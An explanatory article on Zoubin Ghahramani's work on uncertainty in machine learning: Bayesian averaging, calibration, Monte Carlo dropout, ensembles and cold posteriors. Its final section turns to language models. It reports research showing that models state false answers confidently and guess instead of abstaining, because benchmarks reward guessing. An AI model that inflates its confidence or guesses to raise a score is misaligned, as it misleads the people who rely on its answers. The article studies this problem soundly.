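# Zoubin Ghahramani on uncertainty in machine learning and responsible AI progress

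## Who is Zoubin Ghahramani, and why does he put uncertainty at the centre of machine learning?

Zoubin Ghahramani is a British-Iranian researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve with data. According to the University of Cambridge, he was born in Moscow in 1970 and is Professor of Information Engineering at Cambridge and a Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. For about thirty years he has worked on probabilistic machine learning, in which a program assigns probabilities to its possible answers. He believes a machine that acts in the world needs a sound measure of how reliable its predictions are.

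He came to that view while studying neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable weights. They drew him to AI when he was an undergraduate in the 1980s, and after a doctorate at MIT he worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, one of their pioneers. He later built a research group at Cambridge and in 2014 co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that tried to make machines learn from less data. Uber bought it in December 2016 and formed Uber AI Labs from its 15 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber buys Geometric Intelligence to expand its push into AI* (2016). He became Uber's Chief Scientist in March 2017. In a statement Uber published with the news, he said one attraction was that the company's problems concern the physical world, "which is complex and difficult to predict", and that his probabilistic methods were clearly useful there.

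He moved to Google Brain, then one of Google's two big AI research groups, in September 2020, according to Synced's *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020). He headed Brain from 2021 until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind; Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023) names him as Brain's lead at that point. He then joined the merged laboratory's research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu (Google DeepMind, 2023). Kavukcuoglu took charge of the whole laboratory in August 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported.

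### Learning as inference

Ghahramani set out his case in two texts that predate his time at Google. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2015) is a review article in *Nature*. The other is his Strachey Lecture, a computer science lecture he gave at Oxford in early 2017. The university provides a transcript.

Both start from the same picture of learning. Suppose a hospital has gene measurements from leukaemia patients, each labelled with one of the four main subtypes of the disease, and wants to know the subtype of a new patient. The old records do not contain the answer, so a program needs assumptions about how genes and subtypes are related. Ghahramani calls a set of such assumptions a model. A model can be as rigid as a straight line or as flexible as a large neural network. Usually many models fit the records, and they may predict different subtypes for the new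 patient, so the problem involves uncertainty from the start, however good the measurements are.

A model in this sense must make predictions about something observable, since otherwise no data could count against it. It also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities that a modeller gives to the possible explanations before seeing the data. In the lecture, Ghahramani described setting a prior as placing bets on everything unobserved. He thinks these bets are necessary however much data there is. A footnote in the review explains that every prediction involves assumptions, so data alone are never enough. A written prior at least lets critics inspect those assumptions. One can also run the model forwards to generate imaginary data and check whether they look like anything that could happen.

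Ghahramani argues that the bets should take the form of probabilities, rather than some other score, because probability theory is the language for uncertainty, as calculus is the language for rates of change. He rests this on two results. In 1946, Cox asked what rules a numerical measure of belief must obey if it is to fit common sense and give the same answer by every valid route, and found that they are the rules of probability. The second result is the Dutch book theorem, which shows that anyone whose beliefs break those rules is open to a sure loss. Ghahramani's lecture slides *Probabilistic machine learning* (2015) explain it through betting. Someone who is 90% sure of a proposition should accept a bet that pays $1 if it is true and loses $9 if it is false. A person who is 90% sure that it will rain and also 90% sure that it will not would take both bets and lose $8 whatever the weather.

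These arguments only show that a person's beliefs should be consistent with each other. Someone who is 99% sure that the Moon is hollow, and 1% sure that it is not, passes both tests. To match the facts, beliefs have to be updated with data, which this framework does through Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule and averaging

Write D for the data and θ (theta) for one possible explanation of them, such as one setting of a neural network's weights. Bayes' rule is then

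P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

The bar means "given". P(θ) is the prior. P(D | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these data if θ were the true explanation. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the data, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of each explanation after seeing the data, and it serves as the prior for the next data.

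The *Nature* review uses a medical example to show how Bayes' rule combines evidence. A rare disease affects about 11 people in a million. One symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the symptom has about an 880 in a million chance of having the disease. That is eighty times higher than before but still under one in a thousand, because healthy people outnumber the sick by so much that most people with the symptom are healthy. A genetic marker alone raises the chance to about 790 in a million. A patient with both the symptom and the marker has a 6% chance of having the disease.

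A Bayesian method updates a prior to a posterior in this way and then averages its predictions over the posterior. In symbols, the probability of a new observation x is

P(x | D) = ∫ P(x | θ) P(θ | D) dθ

Each explanation makes its own prediction, and each prediction counts in proportion to how probable its explanation now is. "You don't pick the best one or your favourite one," Ghahramani told the Oxford audience. Ordinary neural network training, by contrast, looks for the one setting of the weights that makes the observed data most probable, often with a penalty for extreme values, and the network predicts from that setting alone.

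Averaging also offers a way to compare models. In the lecture he imagined two biologists, one with a model of 3 adjustable parameters and the other with a model of 17. If each tunes the parameters to fit the data, the bigger model will fit better almost regardless of whether it is right. The Bayesian method instead compares how probable each model made the data on average, over all the parameter values that its prior allowed. A very flexible model spreads its probability over a vast number of possible data sets, so it gives little to the one that occurred. A model that is too simple could hardly have produced the data at all. The comparison therefore favours the simplest adequate model, without anyone adding a penalty for complexity by hand.

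### When to act and when to wait

An invented example, not one of Ghahramani's, shows what the averaging can change. One delivery robot has crossed a certain junction 3 times, safely each time. Another has crossed a different junction 300 times, also without an accident. Both have an observed success rate of 100%, and the best-fitting explanation for both is that crossing always works.

Let p be the true, unknown rate of safe crossings at a junction, and take a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of s safe crossings in a row is p multiplied by itself s times, so after s successes and no failures the posterior is proportional to p^s. Averaging p over that posterior gives the chance that the next crossing succeeds:

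(s + 1) / (s + 2)

For the robot with 3 crossings this is 4/5, or 0.80. For the robot with 300 it is 301/302, or about 0.997.

Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, an accident is worth −20 and waiting is worth 0. Crossing is better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 20/21, about 0.952. A robot reaches that threshold after nineteen safe crossings and passes it after the twentieth. At 0.80, the expected value of crossing is −3.2, so the robot should wait. At 0.997, it is about +0.93, so the robot should go. A program that relied on the best-fitting explanation would treat success as certain in both cases and send both robots across.

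That calculation treats one crossing in isolation, though, and a robot that always waits gathers no more experience. Ghahramani's review discusses a related trade-off in Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding the best value of something expensive to test, such as a drug's efficacy. The program keeps a posterior over the unknown quantity and also uses its uncertainty to choose the next test, which it makes where the predicted value and the uncertainty are both high. This use matters a good deal to Ghahramani because he is driven by automation, and a program that chooses its own models and experiments has to keep track of what it is still uncertain about. "It's not that I'm a Bayesian and I just love probabilities," he said at Oxford, and he found it ironic that a field devoted to learning from data employed so many well-paid people to tweak its systems by hand.

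All of this assumes that the probabilities can be trusted. Ghahramani wants them to be calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. He said in the lecture that if a car's software puts the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 0.1, he wants that to mean 10%, so that the car can act on it. He could accept a system that makes mistakes, but "it's not okay for it to be really confidently making mistakes", because then nobody knows when to trust it. He named health care and self-driving cars as areas where that would make a system unusable.

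Whether Bayes' rule gives calibrated probabilities depends on how well the prior matches the world. Suppose a robot assumes that the success rates of a town's junctions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After three successful crossings at a junction, it calculates an 80% chance that the fourth will succeed. If the rates really are spread that way, the fourth crossing will succeed 80% of the time. But if every junction has a success rate of one half, the robot will still calculate 80%, and the fourth crossing will succeed only half the time. Someone therefore has to check the stated probabilities against what happens. Even a calibrated forecast may not be useful. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

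### Two kinds of doubt, and unfamiliar conditions

A probability of 0.80 can come from ignorance or from chance. With the uniform prior, a robot that has crossed its junction safely 240 times out of 300 has a 241/302 chance of success next time, again about 0.80, so it too should wait. For the robot with three crossings, p could plausibly be almost anything from a half to 1, and a few dozen more observations might show the junction to be safe. This is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty: doubt about which model is right, which more data can reduce. After 300 crossings, p is close to 0.8 and more counting will hardly change the estimate. The remaining doubt is data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome itself. More data of the same kind can't reduce it, but a new kind of information could, such as a sensor that detects oncoming traffic. In his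 review, Ghahramani uses "model uncertainty" more broadly, to cover everything from blur in an image, through the values of parameters, to whether a neural network is the right sort of model.

A model may also receive inputs in use that differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. The robot with 300 safe crossings may have made them all in dry daylight. On an icy night its formula still gives 0.997, because the formula doesn't include ice. Ghahramani showed the Oxford audience a graph of a fitted curve and said he would like a system outside the range of its training data to answer, in effect, "I don't really know." Some models are built to behave this way. A Gaussian process, one of his main tools, is a probability distribution over whole curves, and with the usual modelling choices its uncertainty grows with distance from the observed points. This would help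 the robot only if the model's inputs included road conditions.

### The objections and his answers

Ghahramani listed common criticisms of Bayesian methods on one of his 2015 slides. Critics say that the methods are subjective, that priors are hard to choose, and that the assumptions "are usually wrong". Critics also object that the methods require someone to consider all possible hypotheses before seeing the data, that they can take a lot of computing, and that the approximations that make them practical weaken the case for using them on grounds of consistency.

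Ghahramani answers objections to priors by saying that they are subjective but not arbitrary, that even vague ones are useful because data concentrate the posterior around reasonable models, and that the key ingredient is the averaging anyway. His earlier tutorial, *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning* (2005), adds that two people with different priors will converge on the same posterior, given enough data, provided they agree on which explanations are possible. The junction example partly supports this. With a more optimistic prior, equivalent to 19 earlier safe crossings, the chance of success after 300 real crossings is 320/321, still about 0.997 as with the uniform prior. After only 3 crossings it is 23/24, about 0.958, which is just over the threshold, so the robot goes when it should have waited. Convergence helps least when data are scarce and errors are serious, which is when Ghahramani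 most wants a measure of uncertainty.

The requirement to list every hypothesis in advance seems the more serious difficulty. The same tutorial explains that when no setting of the model matches the process that produced the data, the posterior still converges on a single setting, the least bad one available, so a program can become certain of something false. Ghahramani's remedy in the *Nature* review is to use very flexible models, including "nonparametric" ones such as Gaussian processes, whose complexity can grow as data accumulate. This makes it more likely, but does not guarantee, that one of the candidates is close to the truth. If a designer left out the weather, the posterior will not reveal the omission.

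The opposite objection is that with enough data, the posterior of a fixed model shrinks to a point, so averaging over it is unnecessary. Ghahramani replied that flexible models never reach that stage, and that many large data sets are really collections of small ones. A hospital may hold millions of records but only a few facts about any one patient. He acknowledged that neural networks had made great advances in speech recognition, image classification and predicting words in text without explicitly representing uncertainty about their weights. His review excluded such problems and dealt with cases where a decision may depend on the amount of uncertainty. Word prediction has since become the basis of language models, which people now consult on such decisions.

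The remaining difficulty is computation. For one unknown rate, averaging over the posterior takes a line of algebra. A neural network has an unknown for every weight, and a translation network that Ghahramani cited in 2015 already had 384 million of them. For many models, he wrote, nobody knows an algorithm that computes the exact sums in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore approximate, either by drawing random samples from the posterior or by replacing it with a simpler distribution that they fit as closely as they can. He reported that such methods could by then handle millions of data points, and he called doing the job efficiently "the central challenge in the field". This answers the complaint about computation better than it answers the last item on his slide. Cox's argument and the Dutch book theorem apply to exact probabilities, and their guarantees hold for an approximation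 only to the extent that it is close. Researchers have to find out by experiment how close is close enough. For neural networks, many of the experiments have concerned Monte Carlo dropout, a shortcut from his Cambridge group that estimates a network's uncertainty from how much its answers vary when random parts of it are switched off.

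## How can a neural network be made to show how unsure it is?

A neural network that classifies images already produces numbers that look like confidence. Its last layer gives each class a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, only the difference d between the scores matters, and the probability of the first class is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

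If d is 4, the probability is 0.98, and if d is 20, it is about two billionths less than 1. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the training examples, but it does little to constrain the scores elsewhere. For an input far from all the examples, d may reach 20 only because a trend in the scores continues beyond them. The softmax also has no output for "none of these", so a classifier of cats and dogs divides its probability between cat and dog even for a picture of a teapot.

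In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016, first released in 2015), Yarin Gal and Ghahramani, colleagues at Cambridge, trace this overconfidence to the use of a single fitted function. Suppose that half of the functions that fit the training data give d = 20 at some distant point and the other half give −20. Each function alone produces near certainty, but their probabilities average one half. The paper shows how to get such an average with little computation by using dropout, the switching off of randomly chosen units during training, which many engineers already relied on to stop networks from memorising their data. Engineers normally turn all the units back on before using the network. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching units off at random, run the network many times on the same input and measure uncertainty by the spread of the answers.

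### Why dropout resembles Bayesian inference

The argument starts from a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which the output of each is the input of the next. Every Gaussian process needs a covariance function, which sets how closely its values at any two inputs vary together. In their appendix (2015), Gal and Ghahramani choose a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then keep only a finite number of them. The result is a neural network layer whose weights have a prior distribution.

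The next step replaces the exact posterior over those weights with a simpler distribution, q. For each layer, a draw from q has the form

W = M × diag(z)

M is a fixed matrix of weights, and each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A draw from q is therefore the network with some of its units switched off.

It remains to choose M so that q lies as close as possible to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it amounts to minimising

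−∫ q(W) log P(Y | X, W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ P(W))

where X and Y are the training inputs and outputs. The first term measures how badly networks drawn from q predict the outputs. If one estimates it with a single random draw per training example, it becomes the ordinary training loss with dropout switched on. The second term penalises departures from the prior, and comes out approximately as a penalty on the squares of the weights, which engineers often add anyway. Someone who has trained a network with dropout and this penalty has therefore already found M, and can extract uncertainty from the network without retraining it.

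Ghahramani later helped identify a gap in this derivation. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) pointed out that q gives positive probability to weights that are exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian prior gives that value no probability, so the KL divergence is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had proposed adding a little noise to q, and Gal had also suggested rounding all weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective in the limit, and that dropout training does minimise it. They left open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior, so calling dropout "approximately Bayesian" is a weaker claim than it seemed in 2015.

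### Reading the spread

To make a prediction, one runs the network T times with fresh random units off. Call the output of pass t ŷₜ. For a single numerical output, the formulas are

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

The last two terms of the variance together measure the spread of the passes, which represents model uncertainty. The term 1/τ is the data noise, which this version of the method assumes is the same for every input. In the theory, τ = p l² / (2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty on weights, and l is the prior's length-scale.

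Two invented examples show what the spread adds to the average. Five passes on one input give a class probabilities of 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.85, while five passes on another give 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60. Both sets average 0.60, but their standard deviations are about 0.37 and 0.014. The reduced networks give very different probabilities for the first input, which is model uncertainty. For the second, they all give similar probabilities that are not far from even.

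The two kinds of doubt can also be measured separately. If the outcome counts as 1 when the class is correct and 0 when it is not, an average probability of 0.60 gives a total variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Disagreement between the passes accounts for 0.137 of this for the first input and only 0.0002 for the second, and the rest is data noise. The two inputs are equivalent for a single bet on the class, because only the average probability matters. But labelling more examples like the first might well settle which class it belongs to, while labelling more like the second would mostly be wasted effort.

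### The first experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tried the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, then used them to predict values well beyond it. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted a senseless value; turning dropout on left the prediction wrong but made the spread much wider. No model picked up the regular cycle in the data. Uncertainty kept rising with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but levelled off in those with tanh units, whose output does the same. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

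For classification, they showed a network trained on handwritten digits twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle images, the probability of the winning class could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over 100 passes. They suggest that a system should ask a person about such an image. The example is vivid, but a single rotated digit cannot show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

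The regression tests give firmer evidence. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout, on ten standard datasets ranging from 308 to 515,345 examples, with two earlier ways of approximating a Bayesian network: a variational method from 2011 and probabilistic backpropagation from 2015. They measured the typical size of the errors and the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the actual outcomes. Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the smallest or joint-smallest error on nine.

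Some of the margins were small. On Boston house prices, the error was 2.97 for dropout and 3.01 for probabilistic backpropagation, with standard errors of nearly 0.2 on each. On protein structures, dropout's error was clearly lower, at 4.36 against 4.73. Setting the dropout rate to zero on the Boston data raised the error to 3.07 and lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59, so dropout itself did contribute.

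The last test was in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A simulated agent with nine sensors moved around a flat world, where it gained reward from red circles and lost it from green ones. The standard agent took the action that looked best most of the time and a random one otherwise. The dropout agent made one random pass before each move and took the action that looked best on that pass, so it explored more where its passes disagreed. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard agent needed 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still making random moves, while the standard agent was by then concentrating on collecting rewards.

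### Does the doubt shrink as data accumulate?

An agent should explore less as it learns more, and Ian Osband of DeepMind argued in 2016 that dropout does not ensure this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a simple version of the point in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Training with dropout minimises an average loss over the dataset. Copying every example a hundred times does not change that average, so it does not change the best weights or the spread of predictions across passes either. A robot that has seen 3 safe crossings would therefore report the same uncertainty as one that has seen the same 3 results a hundred times over, whereas Bayes' rule would make the second far more confident.

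Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of copies. The lemma also holds the dropout rate and the penalty on weights fixed, but people often use dropout this way. With a fixed rate, the network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and weights that are too small cannot fit the data.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replied in *Concrete Dropout* by letting the network learn the dropout rate. They replace the on/off switches with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so that ordinary training can adjust the rate along with the weights. One term in their objective pushes the rate towards one half, and its influence falls in proportion to 1/N for a dataset of N points. They tested this on points scattered around a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, model uncertainty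 fell and the noise estimate approached the correct value. The learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that uncertainty shrinks at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how fast the method converges or how close it gets to the exact posterior.

### The case for ensembles

A deep ensemble is a simpler approach. Researchers train several networks separately from different random starting weights, average their predictions and treat the differences between them as uncertainty. The predictions tend to be similar where the training data determine the answer and can vary more elsewhere.

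*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the comparison that did the most for the reputation of ensembles. The team, from Google and DeepMind, tested ensembles of ten networks against Monte Carlo dropout, a plain network, variational methods and temperature scaling, which rescales a finished network's scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data. They used photographs, text and 37 million records of advertising clicks, and then introduced distribution shift. For example, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the photographs, at five strengths each.

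Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but failed under stronger shift, and on the advertising data it did worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce that gain, so it did not come from size alone. Dropout did better than temperature scaling on the photographs, and better than ensembles on one measure when the advertising data were most heavily scrambled. A variational method did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems.

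This is awkward for dropout but much less so for Ghahramani's wider case, which depends mainly on averaging over models. Ensembles also average over models, but the basic method doesn't ensure that their members are a fair sample from a posterior. If an agent has never received a reward, for example, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, and their agreement then looks like certainty. Osband and colleagues fix this by pairing each network with a second one, whose random weights stay fixed during training, and adding their outputs together. The second network acts as a prior. They prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure that also adds noise to the data produces exact draws from the posterior.

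By 2022 researchers were asking the same questions about large pretrained models, which learn from broad data before being adapted to particular tasks. *Plex* (2022), by Dustin Tran, Ghahramani and many colleagues, treats reliability as consistent performance on tasks that involve uncertainty, unfamiliar data and learning from few examples. The team devised ten types of task across 40 datasets and reported that their extended vision and language models improved on earlier results.

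### Posteriors that work better when sharpened

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cast doubt on whether a better approximation to the posterior would give better predictions, a possibility that the criticisms of dropout and the success of ensembles leave open. They sampled carefully from the posteriors of two networks, one that classified small photographs and one that judged whether film reviews were favourable. Averaging over the samples, as Bayes' rule prescribes, gave worse predictions than ordinary training.

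"Cooling" the posterior, which means raising it to the power 1/T for some temperature T below 1, improved the predictions. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. The robot with 3 safe crossings would calculate as if it had seen 30, get a 97% chance of success and drive on. Bayesian methods should prevent that overconfidence. Yet for the photographs, temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and calibration.

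Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause. Their sampling seemed sound, because T = 1 performed best on small artificial problems where it had to be best. The usual prior seemed a more likely cause. Networks drawn from it at random gave high probability to the same few classes regardless of the photograph, and changing the prior's width did not remove the effect. They also rejected Wilson and Izmailov's defence that a cold posterior is simply the ordinary posterior of a slightly different model.

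Other researchers have since narrowed the explanation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of three causes alone: a poor prior, training on altered copies of the same images, or curated data, whose labels are more reliable than the model assumes because curators have removed ambiguous cases. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the effect's exact conditions have been hard to identify. The most general answer is in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), which draws on work by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa proving that cooling helps only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less closely than it could.

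According to this explanation, the assumptions are wrong rather than Bayes' rule, as with the robot whose prior did not match its town. But finding the right temperature by trial and error means tuning by hand again.

### What the methods cost

The most faithful methods also need a lot of computation. For the photographs, Wenzel and colleagues went through the training data 1,500 times, compared with 200 for ordinary training, and ended with 27 networks to average. They wrote that as of early 2020 nobody had publicised an industrial use of a Bayesian neural network.

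A compromise that takes less computation is to keep an ordinary network and make only its last layer a Gaussian process. Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, speed this up by evaluating only the few parts of the Gaussian process that matter for a given input. They build on sparse approximations that Ghahramani helped to develop in 2006. On a test with 100 classes of photographs, their method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.7% for a plain network to 4.3%, and raised accuracy from 75.3% to 76.9%. But the log-likelihood got worse unless they started from a pretrained network. Each round of training took about four times as long as for the plain network, compared with almost twelve times for an earlier method of the same kind.

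| Method | Training | Networks to store | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | once | 1 | 1 pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | once | 1 | 10 passes or more; 128 in Ovadia and colleagues' photograph tests |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10 times | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 passes |
| Posterior sampling (Wenzel and colleagues, photographs) | 7.5 times as many rounds | 27 | 27 passes |
| Gaussian process last layer (Zhao and colleagues, 100 classes) | about 4 times as long per round | 1 | about twice as long |

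Zhao and colleagues compare their method with a plain network and other Gaussian process layers, but not with ensembles or dropout, so their results do not show which approach works best in 2026. Ensembles performed best overall in the broad comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, but that comparison dates from 2019 and used networks that are small by current standards. The choice also depends on how much computation is available for training and for prediction. An ensemble of five networks needs less computation per prediction than 128 dropout passes, but all five must be trained. That is a serious obstacle when a single training run is already very expensive, as it is for large language models.

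## Would a better sense of uncertainty make today's AI systems more reliable?

Ghahramani's most recent long discussion of the subject is "The mathematics of AI uncertainty", a 45-minute episode of Google DeepMind's podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, released on 26 August 2026. In a description carried by Moon.fm (2026), the programme's makers write that today's AI "seems to be missing a fundamental human trait: self-doubt" and ask whether better machine uncertainty could be one of the missing pieces in improving AI. Their timecodes list sections on correctness against confidence, the history of the field, Bayesian thinking in AI, uncertainty in the real world, and AGI (artificial general intelligence). The description and timecodes are the programme's wording, not Ghahramani's.

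Language models do produce numbers that could serve as self-doubt. They produce more than one, though, and the numbers can disagree.

### Word probabilities, stated confidence and truth

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word and picking from the likely ones. Suppose someone asks when a little-known composer died. The model might give "March" a probability of 0.3, write "3 March" and then, when asked how sure it is, reply "95%". The 0.3 is an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in text of this kind. The 95% is more generated text and need not match the 0.3, and neither number establishes whether the composer died on 3 March.

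Word probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. "3 March" and "the third of March" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, 2024) addresses this by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. As in Gal's earlier work on Monte Carlo dropout, variation between answers signals doubt, but here it comes from the random choice of words, while the weights stay fixed. The method will miss a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly, because the model will repeat it every time.

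Another approach is to show a model its own answer and ask whether the answer is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" serves as its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced this measure, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

### What training does to calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

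ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here bin b holds n_b of the N answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The first bin has a gap of 20 percentage points and the second has none, so the error is 10 points. Researchers also check whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because a model with zero calibration error can still be as unhelpful as the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day.

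Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that later training could make calibration worse. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.007 after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards answers that earn a high reward, the error rose to 0.074.

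*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. The less probability a model gives to the real text, the larger its penalty. If it gives some group of statements a total probability of 30% when they make up only 20% of the text, scaling those probabilities down reduces the penalty, so training tends to close the gap. Reinforcement learning has a different objective. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns to give the answers they prefer.

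More recent measurements suggest that the damage is more superficial than the GPT-4 figures imply. Moon (2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points between the stage in which the models imitate example answers and the stage in which they learn from people's preferences, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities with a single temperature removed almost all of the difference. The models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones also barely changed, so preference training exaggerated their confidence without destroying the information in it.

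*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's rescaled answer probabilities closely tracked its error rate, with a correlation of −0.97 across bins of confidence. They also predicted when it would decline to answer, and at 77% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Moon's models are small, so the numbers may differ for the strongest models of late 2026. But the models that researchers have measured do have a usable signal of doubt, which usually doesn't reach a reader who sees only the text.

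### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact) to two causes. The first arises in pretraining and would operate even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the classifier is tested on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

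Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can classify it well. But no model can work out a birthday that never appears in its training data, because birthdays don't follow patterns. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the data, which is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

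This proof uses a special sense of calibration, in which the model's probabilities must match the distribution of text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors but would be badly calibrated in this sense. To avoid hallucinating, a model must therefore depart from the distribution of its training text and abstain when it is unsure.

The second cause discourages that. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but it could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

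Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

With L = 3 and p = 0.6, this is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. It should answer only when p is above L / (1 + L), which is 75% here. The delivery robot used the same rule at its junction. To set a threshold t, the grader deducts t / (1 − t) points for each error, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.

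OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, includes a comparison that shows how much the choice of rule matters. The first three columns give two OpenAI models' results, as percentages, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The other columns apply the formula to those results, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
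|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, although three-quarters of its answers are wrong. It scores much lower than the other model once errors carry any real penalty. Even at a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so each would have done better to abstain on every question, though neither had been told that errors would be penalized.

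### What happens when errors cost points

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and told them the scoring rule. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

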